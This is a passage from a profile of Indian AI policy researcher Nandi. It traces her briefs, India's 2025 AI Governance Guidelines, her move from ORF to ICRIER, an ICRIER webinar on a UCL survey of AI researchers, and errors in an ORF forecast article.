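She did not explain the difference. She may have changed her mind, or she may have seen the committee as a realistic first step. The chapter had two other authors, and the brief responded to a government plan that already included the committee. Her auditors could work under either arrangement, though a central regulator would be the more obvious body to license them.

MeitY published its final India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, two months after the brief. ORF's *Brave New World*, an article Nandi wrote with four others, lists trust, fairness, accountability and safety among the guidelines' principles. The guidelines continued to rely mainly on existing laws and proposed a cross-government AI Governance Group to coordinate policy. This group is much closer to the committee in her brief than to the regulator in the January chapter. The similarity is unsurprising,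 since the brief and the guidelines both built on the government's earlier report.

### From ORF to ICRIER

The September brief still describes Nandi as an ORF Fellow. She next appears as "an independent researcher" in *Ethics and Governance of AI* (Kanwar), a report on four webinars that an ICRIER centre held between October 2025 and January 2026. The recording of her session is dated 19 December. In a journal issue that ORF published in January, *Navigating Megatrends for 2026* (Stirling and Karacsony 2026) lists her as a "former Fellow". She therefore probably left ORF in the last months of 2025. Neither ORF nor ICRIER gives a reason.

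The webinar was about a survey of AI researchers by a team at University College London. Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy there, presented the results. The discussants were Nandi and Sadhana Sanjay of IT for Change, an Indian non-profit.

The researchers in the survey were more optimistic than the public about the benefits of AI, especially for education, jobs and household tasks. Both groups worried about disinformation, cybercrime and the use of data without permission. About half of the researchers thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable. Those who did were more likely to favour rapid development and to want experts, more than the public, to take responsibility for it. Many researchers believed people would trust AI more if they understood it better. Social scientists call this the "deficit model" and criticise it for treating disagreement as ignorance.

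The researchers surveyed generally supported public involvement in regulating AI and assessing its effects, but were much less supportive of it in designing systems or training models. In her 2019 report on schools, Nandi had instead asked developers to test the effects on vulnerable groups before release. Kanwar attributes no remark on the survey to Nandi by name, but reports that the discussants as a group raised concerns about how to align AI with the values of a society as varied as India's, how to divide responsibility among those who build and use it, and what education people need to take part in governing it.

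*Brave New World* appeared in the journal's January issue, and ORF Middle East posted it on its site on 12 February 2026. Sarma was the lead author, and another author, Siddharth Yadav, had worked with Nandi on *Digital Dreams, Real Challenges*. The article forecasts the year's developments in AI, quantum computing, digital currencies and nanotechnology. It does not identify who wrote which part, so it is weak evidence of Nandi's own views.

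Its section on AI predicted that governance would remain fragmented, with the United States deregulating, the EU applying strict rules and India somewhere between them. It argued that countries should agree on common values while choosing how to apply them, but noted that most international frameworks are not binding. It also predicted rising energy use and more deepfake fraud.

Some of the article's facts and forecasts are poor. It gives August 2026 as the date the EU's AI Act enters into force, but the Act entered into force in August 2024, and August 2026 was the date set for most of its duties to apply. Its figures for the economic value of AI and the market for military AI come from forecasts made in 2017 and 2019. In the section on nanotechnology, ORF also suggests that the AI boom was slowing slightly and that the models behind ChatGPT might be near their limits. This was soon out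 of date, because AI advanced very quickly during 2026.

ICRIER lists Nandi as a Visiting Fellow on one page and as "Fellow (Consultant)" on another, for its Prosus Centre for Internet and Digital Economy, which had organised the webinars. The centre is named after Prosus, a Dutch technology investor with large holdings in India. Neither page gives a starting date, so it is unclear which post came first or whether she held both at once. It is also unclear what she has written for ICRIER.
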